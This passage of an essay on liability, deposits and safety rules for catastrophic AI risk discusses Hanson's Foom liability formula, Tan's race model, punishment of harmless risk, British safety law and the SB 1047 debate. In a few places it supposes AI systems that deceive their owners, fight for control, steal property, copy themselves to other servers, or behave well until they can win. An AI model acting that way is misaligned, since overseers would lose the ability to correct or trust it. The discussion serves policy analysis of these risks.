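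The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed something similar in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system finds a way to improve itself so quickly that its owners lose control before they notice anything wrong. Hanson would make owners strictly liable for harms that resemble the early stages of this, with damages of:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers for legislators to choose, with M above 0 and F above 1. N counts how many of eight warning signs helped to cause the harm:

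- the system was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owners monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

Suppose M is $10 million, F is 3, and an accident does $10 million of harm. If three of the signs are present, the owner owes ($10 million + $10 million) × 3³, or $540 million. If all eight are present, the owner owes about $131 billion. Hanson would also require insurance where the damages might exceed the owner's wealth.

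The formula leaves juries less to decide than Weil's does, as Hanson intended. Weil finds Hanson's formula arbitrary. It gives every sign the same weight, although stealing a little computing time is surely less alarming than fighting for control. Several signs are also matters of degree, yet a jury's finding that a system was "self-improving" would triple the bill.

### Whether smaller harms come first

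Weil's and Hanson's proposals both base the amount owed on the danger, but require payment only after an injury. They therefore depend on dangerous systems usually causing limited, recognisable harm before they cause unlimited harm.

Hanson expects many systems to try and fail for every one that causes the catastrophe he describes, because success requires so many steps. The system has to find a huge improvement that nobody else has, change its goals, hide this from its owners and then overpower anyone who resists.

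Weil adds that some systems might not try to hide. One whose only goal is to finish a drug trial may have no reason to avoid being caught afterwards. If the threat of punitive damages worked perfectly, no court would ever award them. He points out that the smaller harms don't need to occur for the threat to work, as long as companies think they probably would.

Filan suggests that most systems may do nothing terrible, while the most capable ones do terrible things and get away with it. A system that understood its situation well enough to be really dangerous might also understand that it should behave well until it could win.

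Hanson's argument also shows that failed attempts should be common, but not that they will injure anyone. In the best kind of near miss, engineers notice the system copying itself to another server and shut it down before anyone is hurt. No victim can sue, so neither proposal would charge the company anything, even though it ran the same risk. A breach-based penalty could apply if the company had broken a rule about testing or monitoring.

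The threat of damages could also make the warnings less useful, because companies might train away the small, embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits without fixing their causes. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal with replies to readers. He proposes giving heavy weight to EP, so that a company gains little by preventing injuries unconnected with catastrophe, but EP is among the hardest quantities in the formula to estimate.

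*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives a more hopeful view of insurance against large but survivable disasters. Nobody can insure against human extinction, but if the same failures could cause both, insurers who reduce the risk of survivable disasters will also reduce the risk of extinction. This requires only that precautions against the smaller disaster also help against the larger one, whether or not the smaller one would come first.

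Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if companies expect few smaller harms. As a fallback, he would require insurance that rises with a system's dangerous capabilities, so that a more cautious insurer has to approve the risk. That should help when a developer is overconfident. It helps less if the smaller harms really are unlikely, because the insurer will then expect few claims and charge low premiums.

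The premise seems most plausible for clumsy systems and for people misusing AI, because their failed attempts are likely to be visible and to hurt somebody. It is weakest for a system that can conceal its aims, which is the case that most worries Hanson's and Weil's readers.

### Deposits and the race to deploy

A deposit avoids both the wait for a smaller harm and the difficulty of collecting from a company that can't pay. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (May 2026 draft) includes a deposit in a model of two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

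In the simplest version the winner takes everything. Deploying costs I and wins a prize worth V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both rivals lose D, whichever of them deployed it. The payoffs are:

- for the one who deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the one who waits: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Deploying first is better for a rival whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. Deployment is worthwhile for society only when V exceeds [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π, because both rivals would suffer the disaster.

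Suppose rivals are competing to deploy a system that costs $10 billion to deploy and has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side $1 trillion. The rivals will rush to deploy once the prize is worth about $11 billion, although society should wait until it is worth about $233 billion. If the disaster were ten times worse, society should wait much longer, but the rivals would still rush at $11 billion.

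This result depends on each side assuming that the other will deploy if it doesn't. Tan contrasts it with a RAND study of rivals who have not yet started racing. That study found that restraint by both sides can be stable if the danger is large enough.

Ordinary accident warnings wouldn't slow Tan's race either, since they only raise both sides' estimates of D. They could speed it up if each side thinks it is the safer one. A penalty on the deployer alone could slow the race, because it appears in only one of the two payoffs and so doesn't cancel.

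Tan would therefore have the state collect a breach-based penalty in advance, by making a developer lodge a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying. The developer forfeits the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows.

Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be 2D to make the rivals wait as long as society would want. That is $2 trillion in the example, and Tan concedes that such a sum is impossible in practice when D is the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still make developers wait somewhat longer, but the scheme works better for disasters that are severe and survivable.

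The deposit may not need to be as large as 2D. Tan's equation multiplies the deposit by 1 − π, which assumes that the developer loses it only if the system turns out to be unsafe. In Tan's description, however, the developer loses it for any uncertified deployment. If that loss is certain, the deposit needs to be only 2(1 − π)D, or $200 billion in the example. It is smaller for the same reason that a fine for a dangerous act is smaller than damages for the harm. Few companies could raise even this amount, and the scheme relies on someone being able to certify that a system is safe.

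Tan also accepts that a developer may choose to forfeit the deposit. If losing the race means losing all power to shape what follows, even an enormous deposit can seem worth giving up to win. Tan therefore proposes combining deposits with an agreement to share the prize. In the model, if the loser were sure of half the winnings, neither side would have any reason to deploy first.

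## Whether it is fair to punish when no harm resulted

A forfeited deposit or a fine for missing sprinklers may deter people, but either can seem unjust when nobody got hurt. The objection runs as follows:

1. It is just to punish people only for doing wrong.
2. Doing wrong requires a victim, meaning someone who suffers harm.
3. A harmless breach has no victim.
4. So it is unjust to punish a harmless breach.

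An economist might reject the first premise, since in the simplest models a fine is only a way of changing behaviour. But a state that cared only about deterrence could fine a careful owner to frighten careless ones, as long as nobody found out. Most people would call that unjust, so if the objection fails, it must fail at the second or third premise.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) describes Shooter, who plays Russian roulette once with her sleeping housemate, Target. The gun doesn't fire, and Shooter never does it again. If Target never finds out, she doesn't suffer so much as a fright. Almost everyone would still say that Shooter did something seriously wrong.

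One explanation is that Shooter did harm Target, because a risk is itself a harm. In *Is risk a harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) considers more ordinary cases, such as a driver speeding past children and a doctor operating while drunk. According to Bowen, Finkelstein thinks that people want not to be at risk, so putting them at risk makes them worse off. Bowen replies that people usually want this only because they don't want to get hurt, and that frustrating such a secondary desire does no harm by itself. Other philosophers think that risk harms people by interfering with their autonomy, but this would mean that endangering a baby, unlike endangering an adult, does no harm.

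Bowen's main objection concerns people who do get hurt. Suppose two people risk the same electric shock, one with a 50 per cent chance and the other with a 25 per cent chance. Count the harm of the shock as 100 and, as a crude measure, the harm of the risks as 50 and 25. If both get the shock, the first has suffered 150 and the second 125, although the same thing happened to them.

Finkelstein's solution is that the harm of the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so both people end up at 100. But then the shock makes the first person only 50 worse off than before and the second 75 worse off, which is also hard to believe of identical shocks.

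Bowen concludes that risk is not a harm, or is one only in a few cases, but that Shooter still violated Target's rights. Bowen sketches an account on which people have a right that others not act in ways that could easily have harmed them. Target was in danger even though she slept through it, just as a ball balanced on the tip of a cone is in danger of falling even if it never does. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, similarly distinguishes wronging from harming, using the example of a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian without the pedestrian ever noticing the car.

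Finkelstein would therefore reject the third premise and Bowen the second, so the objection fails on either view. To accept it, someone must think both that risk is harmless and that the law should never punish harmless conduct. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) accepts part of this position, arguing that if liability requires harm, then imposing a risk in the statistical sense regulators commonly use should be neither a tort nor a crime. That would rule out much of safety law, which seems a better reason to doubt that liability requires harm than to abandon the law.

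Bowen's account fits Russian roulette better than a rare catastrophe, because a death with a one-in-six chance could easily have happened. A disaster that requires a long series of unlikely failures may not meet that description. If it doesn't, a company that risked it might violate nobody's rights, however many people could have died. Bowen also mentions the view that people's duties depend on what is best given the evidence. That view handles rare disasters more easily, because a small chance of an enormous loss can be a strong reason for care.

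### Two careless owners and one fire

Suppose two hotel owners save the same amount of money by leaving out sprinklers, and only one hotel burns. Neither owner controlled where the fire started. If the owner of the burned hotel deserves punishment for carelessness, the other owner seems to deserve it too.

In *Harm and Punishment* (1974), Schulhofer criticised American criminal law for making punishment depend so heavily on results. A man who tries to kill his wife is guilty of attempted murder if she escapes and murder if she dies. His actions and intentions may be the same in both cases, and the outcome may depend on the position of the wound or how soon the neighbours arrive.

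Schulhofer discusses careless driving, which is closer to a safety breach because the driver doesn't mean to hurt anyone. Careless drivers who harmed nobody faced little or no penalty, while those who killed someone often went to prison for five years or more. A few received life sentences for murder. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, negligently causing a death was a felony, but recklessly putting someone in danger of death was only a misdemeanour. Recklessness is normally more blameworthy than negligence, because a reckless person knows about the risk.

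Schulhofer thought this pattern might be a relic of the time when criminal law was a means of official vengeance. Some lawyers defend it because most people feel strongly that results matter. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whom Schulhofer quotes, wrote that the law should defer to this "obstinate sense of a difference". In *The criminal law and the luck of the draw*, Kadish acknowledges that the practice is nearly universal in Western law and fits the intuitions of lawyers and the public, but finds it impossible to support rationally.

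In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), Lewis looked for a better defence of punishing successful attempts more severely than failed ones. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, meaning to kill, and Dee hits while Dum misses. They are equally wicked and equally dangerous. The law also can't deter hits separately from misses, because someone who shoots makes no further choice about whether to hit.

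One familiar defence of punishing successful attempts more than failed ones is that success shows how determined the attempt was. Lewis agrees that a more determined attempt deserves more punishment, but thinks success is poor evidence of determination. Even if older criminals generally tried harder, it would be unjust to lengthen sentences according to age.

Lewis's own suggestion is that the law already runs a lottery. Imagine that everyone guilty of attempting murder has to draw a straw, and dies if it is short. A criminal who gave the victim an 80 per cent chance of dying draws from eight short straws and two long ones. Lewis then alters this system in stages:

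- An official draws the straws before the trial and announces the result.
- Winners serve a short prison sentence, so that people still take the trial seriously.
- A re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies.
- The original crime replaces the re-enactment, so the criminal loses if the real victim died.

The last stage is the practice Lewis set out to explain, in which Dee is sentenced to death and Dum gets a short sentence. Lewis claims that none of the changes between stages makes the system more or less just, and that punishing by results is therefore exactly as fair as drawing straws.

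Lewis could not decide how fair such a lottery is. The criminals all face the same odds, and people accept lotteries as equal treatment when a burden can't be divided. Yet one criminal dies and another goes free after the same crime. Lewis thought the lottery's defenders had the better arguments, but he suspected that it was unjust anyway and admitted that he didn't understand why.

Harm-based fines also make punishment depend on luck. In the earlier example of a thousand hotels, a small fine for every owner deterred as well as a huge one for the few whose hotels burned. Fairness is a reason to prefer the small fine, because all the owners did the same thing and the small fine treats them equally. This argument applies only to punishment. It is still reasonable for the owner of a burned hotel to pay damages that the other owners don't, because somebody should compensate the guests for their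 losses.

The argument from luck shows that anyone who would punish the unlucky owner for carelessness has no good reason to excuse the lucky one. It does not show that the state should punish any of the owners, because punishing none of them would also treat them equally.

### Breaches that put nobody at risk

I think breach-based penalties are hardest to justify when it wasn't luck that prevented harm. Suppose a driver reaches a red light at four in the morning, sees that the road is empty for a mile in each direction, and drives through. She could not easily have hit anyone, because nobody was there. She hasn't harmed anybody or violated anybody's right to safety, so the replies to the original objection don't apply to her.

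In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, Husak calls an offence "consummate" if the conduct it forbids causes harm every time. Driving through a red light is nonconsummate, as are most breaches of safety rules. Husak points out that philosophers had worked out the moral limits of the criminal law almost entirely for consummate offences, so their theories largely leave out offences like these.

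The best defence of fining a driver who runs a red light without harming anyone is that the rule has to be general. If drivers could decide for themselves when a red light mattered, some would judge badly, and people with a green light could no longer rely on it. The driver is also claiming an exemption that she wouldn't want every other driver to claim. These are good reasons for a modest fine but not for a prison sentence.

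A company can be in the same position. Suppose a chemical company tests every pressure valve on time and finds they all work, but a manager forgets to sign the record. Nobody was in danger. Inspectors can't watch every test, though, so they depend on accurate records to find the companies that skip tests. That justifies some penalty for the missing signature, but a much smaller one than for a missing test. Regulators could avoid some of these cases by writing narrower rules, if they knew enough to do so.

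Unlike a driver who breaks a traffic rule after checking that the road is empty, a developer that deploys an AI system without having it tested doesn't know whether it is putting anyone in danger. Even if the system later proves safe, deploying it was a risk given what the developer knew at the time.

Rules can also apply before a dangerous activity begins. Alexander (2011), in *Risk and Inchoate Crimes*, argues that people don't deserve punishment for merely intending a future wrong, partly because they could still change their minds, and that such punishment is preventive. A company that hasn't written its emergency plan could make a similar argument while its plant is still under construction, but not once it starts operating without the plan.

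All these worries are more serious for prison than for fines on companies. Prison takes away a person's freedom, while a fine may take little more than the money a company saved by breaking the rule. Companies also choose to enter dangerous industries and can pay people to learn the regulations. It is therefore reasonable for offences punished by company fines to cover more harmless breaches than offences punished by prison. But a very large fine hurts employees and shareholders who broke no rule, and managers can face penalties too, as the director of the Hastings letting agency did.

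### Risk as the offence in British law

A legislature can avoid punishing the driver on the empty road by making it an offence to create a risk. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 does this by requiring employers to protect their workers and the public from risks to health and safety so far as is "reasonably practicable", which means weighing the risk against the burden of reducing it.

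A case against the Science Museum in London tested the meaning of "risk". According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, prosecutors charged the museum after an inspection of its water cooling plant. Two cooling towers contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, a dangerous form of pneumonia, but nobody had caught it. The museum argued that the prosecution had not proved any actual risk to the public.

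The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in March 1993. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* reports that the judges took "risk" to mean the possibility of danger. They thought requiring actual danger would lead to the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act. An inspector who finds the bacteria can therefore act before anyone falls ill.

In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the case of a worker who died when a dumper truck overturned. Inner Temple Library's *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008) records the judges' ruling that prosecutors need to prove only a risk of injury and do not have to identify specific breaches by the employer. The employer must then show that it did everything reasonably practicable.

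The defence had argued that placing the burden of proof on the employer conflicted with the presumption of innocence, according to SHP, a health and safety magazine. The judges disagreed, but accepted that a prosecutor may need more evidence when no injury has occurred. The employer's burden is the least comfortable part of the system, since a careful company with poor records could be convicted. But the employer usually knows far better than the prosecutor what precautions it took.

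The courts have also held that a risk counts only if it is real, not fanciful or hypothetical, according to New Law Journal's *R v Porter* (2008). In that case, a headmaster was convicted after a three-year-old jumped from playground steps, went to hospital with a head injury and died after catching an infection there.

### Scaling the fine to the risk

Under the British sentencing guideline, the sentence depends on the company's turnover and how much the company was to blame, as well as on how serious and likely the possible harm was. *Likelihood of Harm* (Green and Tremayne, 2020) describes a scale of blame that runs from minor failings to deliberate breaches.

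In 2016 a driver for the construction company Mick George Ltd drove a tipper lorry with its container still raised towards high-voltage cables. The container hit the cables or came very close, and flames came from the tyres, but the driver was not injured. The company had put up protective barriers on only one side of the cables.

In *Regina v Mick George Ltd* (2019), the possible harm was death, and the sentencing judge considered its likelihood "medium". For a large company with a medium degree of blame, that gave a starting point of £600,000 for the fine. A low likelihood would have halved it. The company pointed out that it carried out about 422,000 tipping operations a year and had never had a similar incident. The Court of Appeal nevertheless upheld the medium rating, partly because the accident happened within hours of work starting near the cables. It cut the fine from £566,670 to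 £334,000 for other reasons, including the company's fairly low degree of blame.

The likelihood of harm made more difference to Squibb, a demolition company whose workers disturbed asbestos in a London school. An expert estimated that the workers' level of exposure would kill about 90 in every 100,000 people. In *Squibb Group Ltd, R v* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that this made the likelihood of death low, not medium, and reduced the fine from £400,000 to £190,000.

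The jury had acquitted Squibb of a second charge, of failing to protect people other than its employees, although some of those people had probably breathed the dust too. The appeal judges thought the jury could reasonably have decided that Squibb's precautions, such as plastic sheeting and working in the school holidays, were enough, given the smaller risk to these people. Creating a risk is therefore not an offence if the company has taken all reasonable precautions against it.

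Luck still matters in this system, because courts can raise a fine when the breach causes actual harm. In Lewis's terms, a British company that breaks the rules faces a guaranteed penalty and then a lottery for a larger one. That is less unequal than punishing only the companies whose breaches hurt someone.

The guideline fits ordinary workplace dangers better than catastrophes. It places a risk of death at the most serious level of harm, whether it threatens one person or a million. Courts can increase the fine when more people are at risk, but only within limits, and a low likelihood of harm moves the offence into a lower category. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, which is an expected 1,000 deaths, could therefore start in a lower category than a one-in-ten chance of killing one person.

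Courts have more freedom when fining the largest companies. The guideline used to say that courts "may" consider fines outside the usual range for companies with turnovers far above £50 million, and it now says they "should", according to Osborne Clarke's *Health and safety* (2025). But a court would still need some estimate of the danger. Squibb's expert could work from published studies of asbestos, but a court judging the risk of a catastrophe would have no more data than an insurer does.

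## Whether anyone knows enough to write the rule

Whoever writes a safety rule has as little data as that court, and also has to know which precaution would reduce the danger. Sprinklers are an easy case because long experience with hotel fires has shown that they work. Nobody has comparable experience with the most capable AI systems, and the companies that build them usually understand them better than officials do.

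The information objection to breach-based penalties is that they may enforce the wrong precaution where companies understand a danger better than the state does. A company that must pay for harm can choose whichever precaution its own engineers believe in, but one that faces a fine for breaking a rule will take the precaution named in the rule, even if its engineers know of a better one.

The objection assumes that the company has a reason to use what it knows. In the earlier example, a company could spend $50 million to remove a 0.1 per cent chance of a $400 billion catastrophe, which is $400 million of expected harm. Suppose instead that the company must choose between two safety measures, each costing $50 million, and only one works. Its engineers would pick the right one nine times in ten, while officials would pick it only half the time.

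If the company has $1 trillion, liability alone is enough to make it buy a measure, and its choice prevents $360 million of expected harm on average. A rule requiring the officials' choice would prevent only $200 million, so the objection is correct in this case. But a company with $5 billion expects to lose at most $5 million through liability, so it buys neither measure and its engineers' knowledge goes unused. Requiring the officials' choice would then prevent expected harm worth four times the measure's cost, and the rule would be worth enforcing as long as the officials had more than a one-in-eight chance of being right.

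Those odds apply if the wrong measure merely wastes money. Officials would have to be right more often if the wrong measure added to the danger, or if obeying the rule took engineers away from better work.

### What SB 1047 first proposed

The information objection was central to California's dispute over SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and others likely to perform as well.

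Before training one, a developer had to work out whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. Examples included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could rule this out had to certify it under penalty of perjury. Any other developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write and follow a "safety and security protocol", and "implement all covered guidance".

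That last duty was very broad. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, explains that the guidance would come from both a federal standards agency and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The guidance also included industry best practices, including the testing procedures of developers with comparable models. Under a literal reading, each developer would have had to copy its competitors' tests, whether or not those tests worked.

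As introduced, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* required the attorney general to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to believe someone was breaking its rules. Even if nobody had been hurt, a court could fine a developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. A developer that had spent $200 million on a model could face a $20 million fine for having no written protocol.

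Courts could grant injunctions or order a developer to delete its model only after harm had occurred or if there was an imminent risk to public safety. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the attorney general as holding developers accountable for severe harm or imminent threats, but the original text allowed fines without either.

The bill became milder before Anthropic wrote its first letter. In April the California Legislature amended *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) so that the attorney general could sue but no longer had to. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had complained that the certainty developers needed was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". In June the Legislature required developers to give "reasonable assurance" against danger instead of excluding the possibility of it, and added that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

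Companies still doubted that anyone could say what a developer should do. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Rob Sherman, a vice president of Meta, warned that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". By contrast, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the required risk assessments as broadly in line with procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

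Sherman and the committee could both have been right. Several developers assessed their models for dangerous capabilities but had no agreed standard for deciding whether an assessment was good enough.

### Anthropic's case for waiting

By the time Anthropic wrote to the Assembly on 23 July, developers only had to "consider" official guidance. But their protocols still had to include tests that gave reasonable assurance against a catastrophe, and the state could still seek large fines before any harm occurred.

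Anthropic argued that developers knew more than a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models, but that nobody, including the developers, yet knew the best way to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety plan and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Officials who wrote rules this early might be wrong about what worked, and very precise rules could lock the industry into poor practices for a long time.

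Fines can keep developers from improving a safety practice because they make it risky to try a new one. Suppose the law requires a particular test for whether a model can help build a weapon, and a developer's researchers then invent a better one. The developer has to run both tests, or drop the old one and risk a fine if the attorney general doesn't agree that the new one is better.

Anthropic therefore wanted each developer to design and publish its own safety plan and improve it with experience. After a catastrophe, a court would consider whether the plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the catastrophe. If so, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused its model. Developers who doubted the danger could ignore it "at their own peril".

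Anthropic's two points have opposite implications for liability. If nobody knows what works, developers have less private knowledge that liability could put to use. Liability would still let them try different precautions, which could be valuable. But an experiment is useful only if someone can tell whether it succeeded, and a year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that a developer has removed a one-in-a-thousand risk.

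Anthropic's peril is also smaller than it sounds. Under the bill, $500 million of damage counted as a catastrophe. A large developer could pay that much, but the disasters that most worried the bill's supporters could cost more than any developer owns.

Critics of the letter argued at the time that the power to sue over a bad safety plan matters most when a disaster would be irrecoverable, since no court could put things right afterwards. One critic also doubted that courts would judge a plan's quality better than the agency Anthropic wanted to abolish, because judges and juries are not experts in AI either. Anthropic's proposal would still require somebody to decide what best practice was, but only after a catastrophe. The answer might be clearer by then, but it would come too late to prevent the harm.

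The critics also worried that a state that waits for the science to settle may have no agency when it needs one, because dangerous systems might arrive within a few years and a competent agency takes years to build.

Another disagreement was over the bill's requirement that developers describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Anthropic objected that a training run can last months, and that nobody can specify every later test before the run starts. A critic replied that a company unable to write down a repeatable procedure may also be unable to carry it out reliably. Anthropic's objection is reasonable for tests that don't exist yet, but much weaker once a developer has run the test and is about to release the model.

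### What the August amendments changed

In mid-August legislators accepted many of Anthropic's proposals. According to Tech Policy Press, they scrapped the Frontier Model Division, replaced the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and cut back the attorney general's power to seek fines. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". Wiener believed the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many other companies, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

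The final text that the California Legislature sent to the governor allowed the attorney general to seek a fine from a developer under the main safety rules only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It set no such condition on injunctions. The original bill had allowed fines before any harm occurred, but mostly not injunctions.

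A developer that had never written a safety protocol could have broken the law once without paying a fine, provided that nobody was hurt and no threat was imminent. The attorney general could have asked a court to order the developer to write one, but the court could have penalised the developer only if it defied that order.

The bill kept a few breach-based fines for parties other than developers. A cloud computing company could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation if it failed to check the identity of a customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, as could an auditor who deliberately broke the auditing rules. Companies could also be penalised for retaliating against whistleblowers. These duties are easy to define, which may be why the bill kept these fines after dropping those for developers.

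The final bill still required developers to publish their protocols, with secrets removed, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It also adopted Anthropic's idea that the quality of a protocol should count when a court decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care. A court could compare the protocol with those of other developers whose models were similarly powerful, although that would not help much if all the protocols were weak.

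On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It still disliked the power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, which it called "a vector for overreach". It also worried that officials might indirectly prescribe safety practices, because auditors would have to check whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and a state agency would write the rules for audits.

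House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility but told the Assembly's speaker that "substantial problems" remained. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to "premature requirements" based on an underdeveloped science, while some of the bill's supporters called the August changes a watered-down compromise.

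Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), Newsom raised concerns about which models it covered.

That concern is another version of the information problem, because even a law that leaves every precaution to developers has to identify which developers need to take any. By then the bill applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, with a lower threshold for models adapted from them. Officials can check these figures fairly easily, but they measure a model's size, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The bill could therefore have excluded a dangerous model that was cheap to train, or covered an expensive one that was harmless. A state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would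 have risen only with inflation.

### Four kinds of rule

In the July letter, Anthropic called SB 1047's approach "prescriptive". Kohler reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, thought it had a light touch because it let developers design the tests. They disagreed partly because the bill contained several kinds of rule, which take different amounts of knowledge to write.

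| Kind of rule | Example from SB 1047 | What officials must know | How easily they can prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prescribed measure | Be able to shut the model down | Which precaution works | Usually easily, by inspecting it |
| A performance limit | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | How to measure the danger, and how much is too much | With difficulty, if the danger is a rare event |
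| A duty to plan | Write a safety protocol and follow it | What a good plan should cover | Easily if there is no plan, and otherwise only if the plan is precise |
| A duty to disclose | Report a safety incident within 72 hours | What information to ask for | Easily once they know what the company left out |

Officials need to know the most when they prescribe a specific measure, because they have to choose the precaution themselves. But an inspector can often see whether a company has obeyed, for example by checking that a hotel has sprinklers. The duty to be able to shut a model down is nearly as easy to check, since an inspector could ask for a demonstration. However, it would not help against a copy that thieves had already taken, so officials who relied on it alone would have chosen the wrong precaution for that danger.

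A performance limit lets a company choose how to meet it. A factory that must keep the dust in its air below a certain level can buy better filters, enclose its machines or change its materials, and an inspector with a meter can check the result. Such limits suit an industry whose companies know more than the state about how to reduce a danger, as long as the state can measure that danger.

Officials can't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so they have to rely on tests of what a model can do, and a test that finds no dangerous capability may just have been a poor test. The original version of SB 1047 therefore also counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. That made the rule more realistic, but developers would have had to anticipate what experts might manage in future.

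A performance limit can also punish a careful developer for missing a risk that nobody knew about. The original bill tried to avoid this by treating a risk as foreseeable only if another developer with a comparable model, or a standards body, had already identified it. This would have been fairer to developers, but it would also have made the rule weakest against new dangers.

### Making companies follow their own plans

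*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, examines laws that require companies to study their own risks and plan how to control them. These laws apply while a company is planning, technical rules apply when it acts, and performance limits apply when officials can measure the results.

Coglianese and Lazer use food safety as one example. A fish processor and a maker of frozen pies face different dangers, so a single list of precautions would suit neither. The law can instead require each company to identify the points where its food could become contaminated, decide how to control them, and keep records showing that it did. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach is most useful when companies differ too much for one technical rule and officials can't easily measure the results.

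Frontier AI fits the second condition very well. It fits the first less obviously, because only a few companies train the largest models and they use similar methods. But those methods change quickly, so a rule that suits every developer this year may suit none in two years. A duty to plan helps here too, since developers can revise their plans sooner than a legislature can revise a law.

Management-based regulation also addresses part of the information objection. Officials don't need to know the best precaution, because the company proposes it, and the company has a reason to carry it out even if it couldn't pay for a catastrophe. However, officials lose control over how ambitious the plan is.

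A company that doesn't care much about safety can write a plan that commits it to very little. Anthropic acknowledged this in the August letter, warning that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval.

Fines can make the problem worse. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to delay release if the score exceeds a stated limit. Another promises to "consider appropriate testing". If both skip the test, the first has plainly broken its promise, while the second can claim that it considered testing and decided against it. A penalty for departing from the plan would fall on the first developer, which would give others a reason to write vaguer plans.

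The law can reduce this incentive by requiring some precision. SB 1047 would have required developers to state their commitments objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether they had kept them. Anthropic objected to some of the detail because safety plans were still "wet clay". Precision lets a court find that a developer has breached its plan, but it also makes the plan harder to change.

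One compromise is to let a developer change its plan whenever it likes but require it to publish each version. The final bill required a developer to publish any material change within 30 days. A developer could still lower its standards shortly before it would have breached them, but it would have to disclose the change publicly. A stricter law could delay when changes take effect, so that the old plan still applied to any model already in training.

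Box-ticking is a different problem, because it can happen even when the written plan is strict. A company might hire consultants to write an excellent plan and file a signed form for every test, but never let the results affect a decision. An inspector checking the paperwork would find everything in order. To find out whether the plan affects decisions, officials would have to ask what happened the last time a test went badly, or interview the engineers who wanted to delay a release.

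Developers can also take token precautions without a formal plan. Bengio argued that a company can't deal with the irreversible risks of freely downloadable models through "a trivial box-checking exercise", such as banning illegal activity in its terms of service. Requiring a plan improves on this only if someone examines whether the precautions could work.

Reviewing developers' plans brings back some of the information problem, but less of it, because an official only has to spot serious gaps in the precautions, not invent them. Comparing several developers' plans makes those gaps easier to spot. If four plans include tests of whether a model can deceive its developers and a fifth doesn't, the official can ask the fifth developer to explain why.

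### What a duty to disclose can do

Disclosure rules take the least knowledge to write, because officials can require a developer to publish its test results without knowing what results would be acceptable. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi considered transparency the main thing the bill would have added to existing law.

A duty to disclose does not by itself make a model safer. A developer could comply by announcing that its model had failed every test and then releasing it anyway. Bad publicity might shame the developer into waiting, but a company racing its rivals may not care enough to delay.

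The better argument for disclosure is that it helps people write the other kinds of rule. Reports of near misses would show officials which precautions had failed, so they could require better ones without waiting for a catastrophe. Fining a company for hiding a near miss also requires only a clear definition of what to report and some way of discovering what the company left out, not a theory of AI safety.

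A badly designed disclosure rule can discourage developers from learning about risks. A developer that must report every alarming test result, and fears a lawsuit over each one, might stop running the tests most likely to produce them. A law can counter this by penalising a failure to test as well as a failure to report, and by treating an honest report more leniently than a concealed failure. The first version of SB 1047 did little to encourage honesty in this way, but by April the bill protected developers who had exempted a model from the safety duties by a good-faith mistake, provided that they reported the mistake promptly and stopped running the model until they complied.

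### What counts as established practice now

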